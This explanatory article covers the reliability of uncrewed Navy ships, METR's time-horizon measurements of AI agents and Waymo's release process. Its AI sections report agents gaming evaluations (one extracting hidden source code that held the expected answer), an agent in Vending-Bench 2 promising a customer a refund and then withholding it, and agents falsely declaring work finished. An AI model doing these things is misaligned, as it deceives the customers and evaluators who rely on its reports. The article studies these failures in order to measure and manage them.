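Engineers aboard an ordinary ship spend much of the day fixing small faults, such as clogged fuel filters and leaking pipe joints. Automation lets a ship sail with fewer engineers, but removing the last one makes a much bigger difference than removing the first, because nobody is left to make repairs. If a small fault occurs once every four days on average, and stops the ship unless someone fixes it, an uncrewed ship has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of completing a 30-day voyage.

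A good record with a crew aboard is therefore poor evidence of how the same machinery will perform without one. The US Navy got some idea from its trial ships of what goes wrong first without a crew. Sensors foul, fuel systems malfunction and software needs attention, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Congress Wants Navy Drone Ships Built With No Crew Option* (2025).

A second engine helps with some of this, but dirty fuel can stop both engines. A tug can reach a drifting ship, unlike a submarine stuck under an ice shelf, but other ships have to keep clear until the tug arrives.

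### Collision rules that assume a crew

The international collision regulations of 1972, or COLREGs, apply to every vessel on the high seas, with or without people aboard. Some of the rules are easy to program. When two power-driven vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must give way, and the other must hold its course and speed. But the vessel holding its course may manoeuvre once it becomes "apparent" that the other is not giving way, and it must do so once the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. The regulations specify no distance or time for either point. They also require a proper lookout by sight and hearing, and whatever precautions "the ordinary practice of seamen" calls for. An officer judges these matters from experience and small signs, such as whether anyone is visible on the other vessel's bridge.

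A July 2025 Navy solicitation, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), lists as "highly desired" an uncrewed vessel that classifies other ships and avoids them in line with COLREGs, in poor visibility and when radio emissions are forbidden. The vessel should also continue safely if it loses contact with its controllers. Radar is a radio emission, so in fog a ship under this restriction would depend on cameras that show very little and on hearing other ships' fog signals. COLREGs require proper use of radar if a vessel has a working set. Crewed warships also sail with their radar off, but they have lookouts and an officer who can decide when the fog is too thick to continue without it.

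The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has drawn up a code for autonomous cargo ships, which does not cover warships. Under the timetable that the IMO's safety committee set in 2025, a voluntary version comes in 2026 and a binding one takes effect in January 2032, after some years of experience with the voluntary one. The drafters agreed that each ship must have a human master who is responsible for it, though the master may be ashore. This makes the master answerable for a collision, but a programmer still has to decide what counts as "apparent".

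### What the prototypes have done

The Navy's experience comes mostly from a handful of ships. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the programme that produced Sea Hunter, and the contractor Leidos later built an improved version called Seahawk. A separate Pentagon project, Ghost Fleet Overlord, produced four larger vessels, including Ranger, Nomad and Mariner, at a cost of about $370 million over three years. DARPA's newest ship, Defiant, has no provision for people at all. These are some of their longer runs, with one by a much smaller Navy boat, the T38 Devil Ray:

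| Vessel | Run | People involved |
|---|---|---|
| Sea Hunter, 2018–19 | California to Hawaii and back | People from an escort vessel boarded briefly to check electrical and propulsion systems |
| Ranger, 2020 | Over 4,700 nautical miles, Gulf Coast to California | 97% in autonomous mode |
| Nomad, 2021 | 4,421 nautical miles, Gulf Coast to California | 98% in autonomous mode |
| Defiant, 2025 | Over 1,100 nautical miles in five days | No provision for a crew |
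| T38 Devil Ray, 2026 | 192 hours, about 400 nautical miles out and back | Nobody aboard and no escort |
| Sea Hunter, 2026 | Over 2,000 nautical miles, Hawaii to California | Autonomous, according to Leidos |

The Pentagon and Leidos announced the figures for the first three voyages at the time. Defense-Aerospace reports the figures for Defiant, and Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) gives those for the Devil Ray.

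The percentages give limited information about how well the ships operate without a crew. Three percent of 4,700 nautical miles is about 140, and a crew is most likely to take over in ports, canals and heavy traffic, where the judgement is hardest. The percentages also measure only who was steering, so a ship can spend a whole day in autonomous mode while an engineer below changes its filters. Ranger and Mariner can carry a crew, and Defense-Aerospace notes that a crew option "can hide reliability gaps for a while". By that standard, the Devil Ray's eight days are better evidence of reliability than Nomad's 4,421 miles, although the boat spent much of the time holding its position.

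Leidos (2026) reports over 200,000 nautical miles and 14,000 hours of "safe autonomous operation" across all its vessels and software. If "safe" means no collisions, the 3/T bound puts the collision rate below one per 4,700 hours at sea, or about 195 days. But the totals combine different vessels and more than a decade of software versions, and Leidos does not report how often a person stepped in.

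### The 720-hour demonstration

*H.R. 6395* (2020), a U.S. House bill, proposed a ban on buying large uncrewed ships until the Navy had certified that the technology was mature. The defence act for 2021 then made development of the large ships conditional on a test in which the engine system ran for 720 hours (30 days) without maintenance.

A team using Caterpillar engines was the first to pass the 30-day engine test, in December 2023. *U.S. Navy Successfully Completes Large Unmanned Surface Vessel Testing Milestone* (2023), from the Navy's ship-buying command, NAVSEA, reports that the test took place on land in Virginia and began with 100 hours of pre-testing. NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Achieves Significant Engine Testing Milestones for Large Unmanned Surface Vessel* (2024) says that to pass, a system had to have no fault that would need maintenance of any kind within the 30 days. By the end of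 2024, six teams had passed with different engines from Caterpillar, Cummins and MTU.

NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024) says the last test took place in Utah from 19 June to 5 September, which is 78 days for a 30-day run. The extra time may have gone to setup and pre-testing, or to an earlier run that stopped short. If the system passed only after several attempts, the result is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt.

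In December 2025 Congress repealed the 2021 rule and put the test into the contracts instead. Section 122 of the new defence act, which the Congressional Research Service reprints, applies to medium as well as large vessels. Any construction contract the Navy signs must require a demonstration of "not less than 720 continuous hours" without repair or maintenance on the main propulsion system, including fuel and lubricating oil, or on the electrical system. The Navy may not accept delivery until it has certified to Congress that the demonstration succeeded. Until then, it may pay small businesses no more than 90% in contract financing, and other companies no more than 80%. The builder can start work on the hull before the demonstration, but bears part of the cost if the engine fails.

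### What a clean month shows

After T = 720 hours without a failure, the 3/T bound gives a failure rate below 3/720 per hour with 95% confidence. Testers can therefore claim only that the mean time between failures is more than about 240 hours, or ten days. A system with a mean of exactly 240 hours would have a probability of exp(−720/240), about 5%, of completing a 30-day voyage without a failure.

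This last figure doesn't depend on the failure rate being constant. The test is a single attempt at a 30-day run, and it succeeded. A design that succeeds one time in twenty would pass such a test 5% of the time, so one pass cannot exclude it at 95% confidence. With n clean runs and no failed ones, the lowest success rate that remains plausible is 0.05^(1/n):

| Clean 30-day runs, no failures | Chance of completing a 30-day voyage is at least |
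|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

One test rig would need about two years and five months to complete the 29 runs. The Navy's six passes involved six different engine systems, so if they were counted as six runs, the 61% would describe the average of the six systems rather than any one of them. Counting them this way would also assume that there were no failed attempts.

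The test is stronger evidence than the 5% figure suggests. The engines were commercial models that engineers knew a good deal about, although mostly from use with regular maintenance. Many of the expected faults also come from gradual wear, such as oil breaking down or filters filling up, and for these a month without failures is strong evidence about shorter voyages. If failures follow a Weibull distribution with shape k = 3, which means a steeply rising failure rate, the worst design that remains plausible after the test has a 99% chance of completing a 100-hour voyage. With a constant failure rate, that chance is only 66%.

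A larger gap is that Section 122 doesn't cover steering, sensors, communications or the software that drives the ship. If a ship needs five such systems and each independently has a 95% chance of lasting the month, the ship has about a 77% chance. The law also accepts a test on land, where the engine isn't exposed to rolling or salt air. At least one company has voluntarily gone further. Blue Water, which is developing autonomous ships, has run its propulsion system for more than 1,000 hours at sea, with power generation and a full set of sensors, according to Marine Link's *Blue Water Surpasses 1000 Hours of Ocean-Based Testing* (2026).

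### A season at sea without an engine room

The American company Saildrone has kept small uncrewed boats at sea for far longer than the Navy's 30-day engine test, mainly because the boats have less to maintain. Its research boats use the wind to move and solar panels to power their instruments. In 2019, one sailed around Antarctica in 196 days, covering about 22,000 kilometres.

Saildrone's boats have spent successive Atlantic hurricane seasons collecting data for the US weather and ocean agency. They return to port for servicing between seasons, which limits how much wear builds up, and people ashore watch them by satellite. None of this transfers easily to a warship. The Antarctic voyage averaged under three knots, and a boat at that speed has plenty of time to avoid a ship and does less damage if it fails to. A vessel that carries 25 tons at 25 knots needs a large engine, along with fuel,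 oil and cooling systems that Saildrone's research boats don't have.

### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents in Navy tests of small drone boats. In July, a boat built by Saronic stalled off California. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a boat built by BlackSea Technologies hit the stalled boat from the side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Some weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water.

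Reuters' sources blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside companies. This account is anonymous and second-hand, but it suggests a weakness that a longer engine test would not find. The Navy prefers to buy the hull and the autonomy software from different companies, and its 2025 solicitation asked for open interfaces so that it could swap the parts. Each new combination may behave in ways that did not appear when the parts were tested separately. The July collision also required two failures, because the first boat stopped where it should not have and the second did not avoid an obstacle directly in front of it.

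Neither accident had much to do with long missions, since people were close by in both. Saronic has also run endurance tests to find weak points before the Navy does. In one, described in WorkBoat's *Saronic runs endurance trials on Corsair ASV for Navy program*, eight of its 24-foot boats spent a week operating more than 70 nautical miles offshore, with staff on supporting craft.

### The trials and orders of 2026

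In March 2026 the Navy cancelled its existing competition for uncrewed ships and invited companies to bring vessels that were close to ready. It chose seven companies: Sea Machines, Leidos, Saronic, Galliano Marine Services, PacMar Technologies, Birdon and Huntington Ingalls. Testing at sea was due to start in July, and each company that completed it would receive $15 million and become eligible for orders.

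Barrett (2026), in *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing*, describes the solicitation's requirements. A vessel had to be able to travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots with 25 tons on deck in moderate seas, and to survive much rougher seas (sea state 7). It had to run autonomously by day and night, including with all radio emissions off, and monitor its own condition and report it to the operators.

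A ship travelling at 25 knots covers 2,500 nautical miles in 100 hours, or about four days. The Navy has said it wants ships capable of deployments lasting weeks, so even a vessel that covered the full distance in the trials without a fault would have been tested for only part of a deployment. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a clean record, a ship that has run for 100 hours without a failure has a 12% chance of running for another 720 hours (30 days) without one. A ship can stay at sea longer at a lower speed, but a trial at 25 knots doesn't test that longer voyage.

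All seven companies completed the first phase. *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (Ceder, 2026) reports that on 29 September the Navy ordered 30 vessels, ten each from Galliano, Huntington Ingalls and Saronic, at an average of $40 million each. The first are due before the end of September 2027. As worded, section 122 covers these agreements, so each builder should have to complete a 720-hour demonstration before it can deliver. The cap on payments would hold back at least $8 million on a $40 million ship if the builder is not a small business.

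Leidos announced in early September that Seahawk, one of the older prototypes, was already operating with the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts. On 29 October, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* (Seck, 2026) reported that a medium vessel was deploying for the first time. This was the first regular deployment with a carrier group, but four prototypes had already spent five months in the Pacific on an experimental cruise that ended in January 2024.

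Seahawk has had a lot of human support while preparing to deploy with a carrier group. A Navy photograph by Plummer (2026), in *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel*, shows a sailor steering it from a local remote-control station in April. Naval News' *U.S. Navy drills in at-sea USV fueling ahead of CSG deployment* reports that the Navy also practised refuelling it at sea from a tanker. Sailors from the carrier group can probably repair it during the deployment, so a successful deployment will not by itself show how long it can operate alone.

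### Proving reliability first or learning through use

The Navy argues that it has tested uncrewed ships enough to move quickly. In *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, Gassler and Trinque (2026) told the Senate in April that years of work with Sea Hunter and the Overlord ships, together with private investment, had made the technology mature enough to skip further government-funded prototypes. They also argued that the Navy can accept more risk with these ships than with crewed ones. That seems fair for risks to the ship itself, since losing it would cost money but would not kill any sailors.

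Another argument is that some questions cannot be answered on a test range. Josh Richards, writing in The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026), accepts that a 2,500-mile voyage demonstrates endurance, but thinks sailors also need to find out whether the Navy is asking for the right ship, which is a question of validation rather than verification. Bryan Clark, a retired submarine officer quoted in Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*, says Seahawk's deployment might show that such ships need refuelling too often, which would expose vulnerable tankers. It might also show that they can be slower because they work far from the carrier. If so, the 25-knot requirement would be a waste of money, and testing ships against it would not reveal that.

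Congress has the better argument about money, because once the Navy has ordered ten ships of one design, a weak cooling pump is a problem in all ten. Lawmakers have also worried that the Navy is buying ships before it knows how to use them. Breaking Defense reports that a House draft from May 2026 would require the Navy, before it accepts an uncrewed ship, to confirm that it has worked out how it will operate such ships.

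Early use can produce evidence of mechanical reliability much faster than a test rig can. If the ten ships of one design each spent three months at sea, they would complete 30 month-long runs between them. If none of them failed, that would be enough to show a 90% chance of finishing a month. This works only if the Navy records every fault and every repair party visit, and if the ships stay the same in the meantime. Starting deliveries with two or three ships of each design would give much of the same information with less money at stake.

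Collisions are harder to learn about this way, because the people on the other vessel have not agreed to take part. Section 122 requires a month of evidence about the engine but none about how the ship behaves in traffic. The Navy could ask for that evidence separately and get much of it before delivery by staging encounters with other boats, provided those boats are handled as badly as boats in real traffic.

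## AI agents on computer tasks that last hours or days

A test rig can complete only twelve 30-day engine runs a year. AI agents are much quicker to test because evaluators can run hundreds of copies at once and then reset them, so there is a good deal of data on how their success rate falls as tasks get longer.

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions toward a goal. The model reads the goal, picks an action such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result, and repeats this until it judges the task finished. The scaffold is the software around the model that carries out the actions. The context is the text the model works from, and the model's earlier mistakes stay there unless the scaffold removes them.

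### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed with a given reliability. The measurement has three steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
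2. The agent attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and people review any that look like cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length, and reads the horizons off it.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, T₅₀ is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls.

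The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a 10-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can run for 10 hours. A task also has to be one connected piece of work, so METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) reported the first estimates of AI models' 50% horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Nearly all the tasks involved software, and agents did much worse on the less structured ones.

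### The 2026 figures and their limits

Horizons have since grown faster than that. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

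The interval is so wide because the test had very few tasks that were hard enough. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only five tasks of that length among 228. The human times for long tasks are also poorly supported, because when METR (2026) released the suite in January, it had measured them for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

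ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this matters in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, so the trend is much more robust than any single model's horizon.

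Cheating is a bigger problem. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it exploiting the tests more often than any earlier public model on the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how the evaluators treat such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
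|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The case also shows that success on a long task depends on what the scoring program accepts.

METR updated its method in November, using tasks that would take people far longer. The full title of its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

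The same update also covered tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. The newest models also still fall short on ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes Hong's test of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, in which none met the group's standard for an employee.

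### Ord's constant failure rate

An operator usually needs better than even odds. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to get from the 50% horizon to a stricter one. As Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, describes it, the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, counted in human minutes. The chance of success is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

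so T₅₀ acts as a half-life, as in radioactive decay. This is the survival formula again, with λ = ln 2/T₅₀. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with even odds of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

To find the longest task on which the agent succeeds with probability p, set S(t) equal to p and solve for t:

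t = T₅₀ × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours completes tasks of that length half the time. Its 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours (10 × 0.322), and its 99% horizon is about 9 minutes (10 × 0.0145 hours), so it would be dependable only on very short tasks.

Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of a series of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole task. This would suggest that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seem better at it. In METR's data, people succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate implies about 6% success at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

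### Evidence that the rate is not constant

The prediction can be compared with METR's 80% horizons. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025) gives those for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*. The figures for Opus 4.6 are METR's first estimates. METR later lowered the 50% figure to about 12 hours after correcting an error in its analysis.

| Model | 50% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant rate |
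|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours | 63 minutes | 4.7 hours |

The first model fits well enough, given the noise, but the other two fall well short of the prediction. (Three models are too few to show that the gap is widening, and METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.)

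Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after another analyst fitted a Weibull distribution to METR's data. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports that the shape k came out below 1 for every model, which means a falling failure rate. Most models were near 0.6, and people were at 0.37. For the agent with a 10-hour horizon, the change makes a large difference at both ends:

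| | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 90% horizon | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |

So the agent is better at very long tasks than Ord first thought, and less dependable on short ones.

METR records whether each attempt succeeds, not when it fails, and the Weibull curve compares tasks of different lengths. The falling curve therefore does not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve even if the failure rate were constant within each task, as happened with the mixed fleet of survey boats.

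METR's results for GPT-5 point to such a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would be expected to succeed in all six attempts on only one task in 64. An operator can therefore learn which kinds of task the agent handles, but trying again will not help with the third that it always fails.

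The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

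The 99% horizon is very uncertain. Ord notes that a Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull estimate of this horizon can be a twentieth of the logistic one. METR does not publish a 99% figure because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Even for one task length, showing a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence takes 299 attempts without a failure. At six attempts per task, that requires about 50 tasks, and more in practice because repeated attempts at the same task are not independent.

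Faster progress will shorten the wait for reliable agents, but how much depends on how an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If all horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon will reach a given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon with a constant failure rate, and about three years after it with k = 0.6.

Outside the test suite, horizons may be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimates what METR would have measured from scores on another index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but noise alone can't easily explain gaps this large.

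### What changes during a long run

Time horizons are calculated from whether agents finish tasks, so other experiments are needed to show what happens during a task. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of the company Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending-machine business. The agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order stock, set prices and collect the cash. Each step was easy, but a run could use more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

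In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of about $2,200, against $844 for one human player, but its worst run ended with less than it started with. In some runs, a model forgot an order or wrongly assumed that goods had arrived, and never recovered. In one, Sonnet decided to close the business, saw that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so running out of memory is probably not the cause.

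Newer models have surpassed these scores. In Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a full year, Opus 4.6 started with the same $500 and averaged about $8,000. It stayed on task, but Andon Labs also caught it promising a customer a refund and then deciding not to pay. Its instructions were to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance. An operator watching only the balance would have seen steady success and missed the broken promise.

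*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) investigates the cause of such decline using a task with planning and knowledge removed. The model received a table of words and numbers, and at each turn it had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. If the failure rate is constant, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing 693, so a small gain in accuracy per step allows a much longer run.

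But accuracy per step fell over the run. To find out why, the researchers gave models artificial histories of their own past answers, with different shares of wrong answers, and tested the same later turn. The more errors the history contained, the more errors the model made. This was also true of larger models. In terms of the earlier survival curves, the failure rate rises after a failure.

According to the same paper, models that reason step by step before answering did not show this effect, and GPT-5 could do more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. Leading agents now reason this way, so the finding applies mainly to older or cheaper models. The adding task is also unusual in that a wrong total leaves the table intact, whereas a wrong edit to a program affects everything the agent builds on it.

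Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance (errors that differ from one attempt to the next) rather than bias (errors that repeat). They measured this by asking models the same questions many times. Larger models were more consistent on easy tasks, but not generally on hard ones.

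Inconsistent errors make a system harder to predict, whereas a tester can find a consistent error once and correct it. The researchers reduced the variance by combining several attempts. They used 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, so the size of the effect may have changed. Greater accuracy alone would not remove it, because the study measured how consistent the errors were, and errors can become less consistent while their number falls.

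Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between accuracy and reliability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Two agents may both average 80% on ten tasks, but if one always succeeds at the same eight and the other has an 80% chance at each, users can plan around only the first agent's failures. The paper measures reliability in twelve ways, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Across 14 models on two benchmarks, accuracy rose much more than reliability over about 18 months. Those models predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, which may be more reliable, but a higher score on METR's tasks would not be enough to show that.

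### Keeping a team of agents on course

Developers divide long projects into pieces and check each one, rather than waiting for agents that can work for a week without a mistake. The earlier example agent, with a 10-hour horizon and a constant failure rate, would complete a 40-hour project in one unchecked run only 6% of the time. The same agent completes a one-hour piece on 93% of attempts. If the project can be divided into 40 such pieces, and a test after each piece catches every failure and sends the agent back to try again, the project always gets done, and takes about 43 hours' worth of attempts on average.

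The result depends heavily on how reliably the test catches failures. If it misses one in ten, the chance that the finished project has no hidden fault falls to about 75%. The calculation also assumes that a retry has the same chance of success as a first attempt, which is untrue if the agent always fails some tasks.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes the basic arrangement for a single agent building a program. The first session lists the features the program needs and marks them all as failing. Each later session starts with a fresh context, reads a progress file and the record of past changes, checks that the program still works, and adds one feature. It then saves a checkpoint that later sessions can return to. Without this arrangement, agents tended to attempt everything at once, or to see some progress and declare the job finished.

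In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini (2026), an Anthropic researcher, used similar methods with a team of 16 agents. Over about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a roughly 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that could build a working version of the Linux operating system. The agents had no manager. Each claimed a task by writing a small file, so that no two would do the same work, and merged its changes into a shared copy when it was done. Some agents had special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design.

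Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because agents given a wrong test solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks that every change had to pass. Compiling Linux was one huge task, and all 16 agents kept running into the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini then had an established compiler, GCC, build most of the files and the new compiler build a random selection. If the result failed, the fault lay in the files the new compiler had built, and the agents could work on different bugs at once.

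The coding company Cursor tried letting agents coordinate as equals and found that they held on to shared files for too long and avoided difficult work. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) describes the system that replaced this, in which planner agents create tasks, workers carry them out, and a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. With this system, agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. Each new cycle starts with fresh context, much as software is restarted to counter aging, because Cursor still needed regular restarts to stop agents from drifting off course or fixating on one idea.

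Both companies sell the tools they describe, and a report on one successful project is little evidence of how many others would succeed. The two projects also suit the method, because compilers and browsers have public standards and large collections of existing tests.

A reviewing agent that is a copy of the worker may well miss the worker's mistakes, much as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment made some of the same mistakes. An agent may also cheat on its tests if it can read or change them, so they need to be kept where it can do neither. Metavert reports that on METR's tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

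### Checkable results and irreversible actions

If someone notices faulty code before people use it, the failed attempt wastes only some computing time. But a payment to the wrong account, a deleted archive or an email to a customer may be impossible to undo, so testing afterwards is too late to prevent the harm.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed framework that nobody has yet tested in practice, separates the two parts of the problem. For one kind of failure,

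expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

If an agent makes a mistake in one coding task out of 100 and tests catch 95% of its mistakes, a fault gets through once in 2,000 tasks, and the programmers can usually go back to the last checkpoint. If the same agent sends 500 payments a day with no check, about five go wrong every day. To match the coding agent's rate of uncaught mistakes, it would need to make 20 times fewer mistakes on payments, which are also harder to undo. That means succeeding 99.95% of the time. Under Ord's first model, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human 10 hours reaches 99.95% only on tasks that take a human about 26 seconds or less.

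Making several attempts and keeping the best one doesn't help here either, because payments can't be discarded the way spare drafts of a program can.

An operator can often lower the other two terms more easily than the failure rate. Srivastava gives the example of an agent that issues refunds, where the company's server rejects any refund above a limit, whatever the model writes. The limit holds however long the agent runs. It doesn't stop many small wrong refunds, which require a cap on the daily total and someone to look at the complaints. An operator can also hold irreversible actions for review, as JPL's engineers did when they checked Claude's routes before the rover drove them. Review takes time, though, and an agent that needs approval for every payment saves the person approving them very little work.

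## Waymo's driverless cars before and after release

No one can review each of a driverless taxi's turns in advance, so its maker has to judge the software before release and then monitor how it performs. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the largest public record of doing both. It opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020 and now runs thousands of cars, which all receive each new version of the software.

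### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo tests its software in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads (*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, 2020). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that Waymo then applies to the results. The overall standard is "absence of unreasonable risk", meaning that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

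Several criteria compare the software with human drivers. To predict the collision rate, analysts combine crashes and near misses from testing and past service with simulations of how such events might have turned out, then compare the predicted rate per million miles with a human rate. To test collision avoidance, they put the software in conflicts that another road user starts and compare the outcome with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. This is a harder standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

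Other criteria set target rates for improper stops and traffic violations, or cover cybersecurity, unresolved bugs and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists. The twelfth criterion requires constant monitoring of the deployed cars and the power to suspend all or part of the service.

The expert in charge of each method reports to a committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. The board decides whether and how to release a version. It can spread the software through the fleet gradually, exclude conditions such as dense fog, cap the total mileage and give each city a different share of it. If a version might cause one injury crash per million miles, a cap of five million miles limits the expected number of these crashes to five.

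Waymo applies the same review to new cities and new vehicle models, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). In California it also needs permission from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which approved Waymo's current type of service one area at a time. A Waymo filing records one such approval, on 21 November 2025.

A separate team, also within Waymo, writes the safety case, which argues that the criteria are right and that the methods behind them work. Waymo has not published the targets that a release must meet, so outsiders can examine the reasoning but cannot check whether a particular version passed. The board has no formula for combining the twelve results and has to use judgement. Favarò and colleagues think nobody can yet add up such different risks into one number.

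*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) points out that Waymo treats its acceptance criteria as predictions until the cars are in service. The crash record is the main check on those predictions.

### The crash record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages:

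| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

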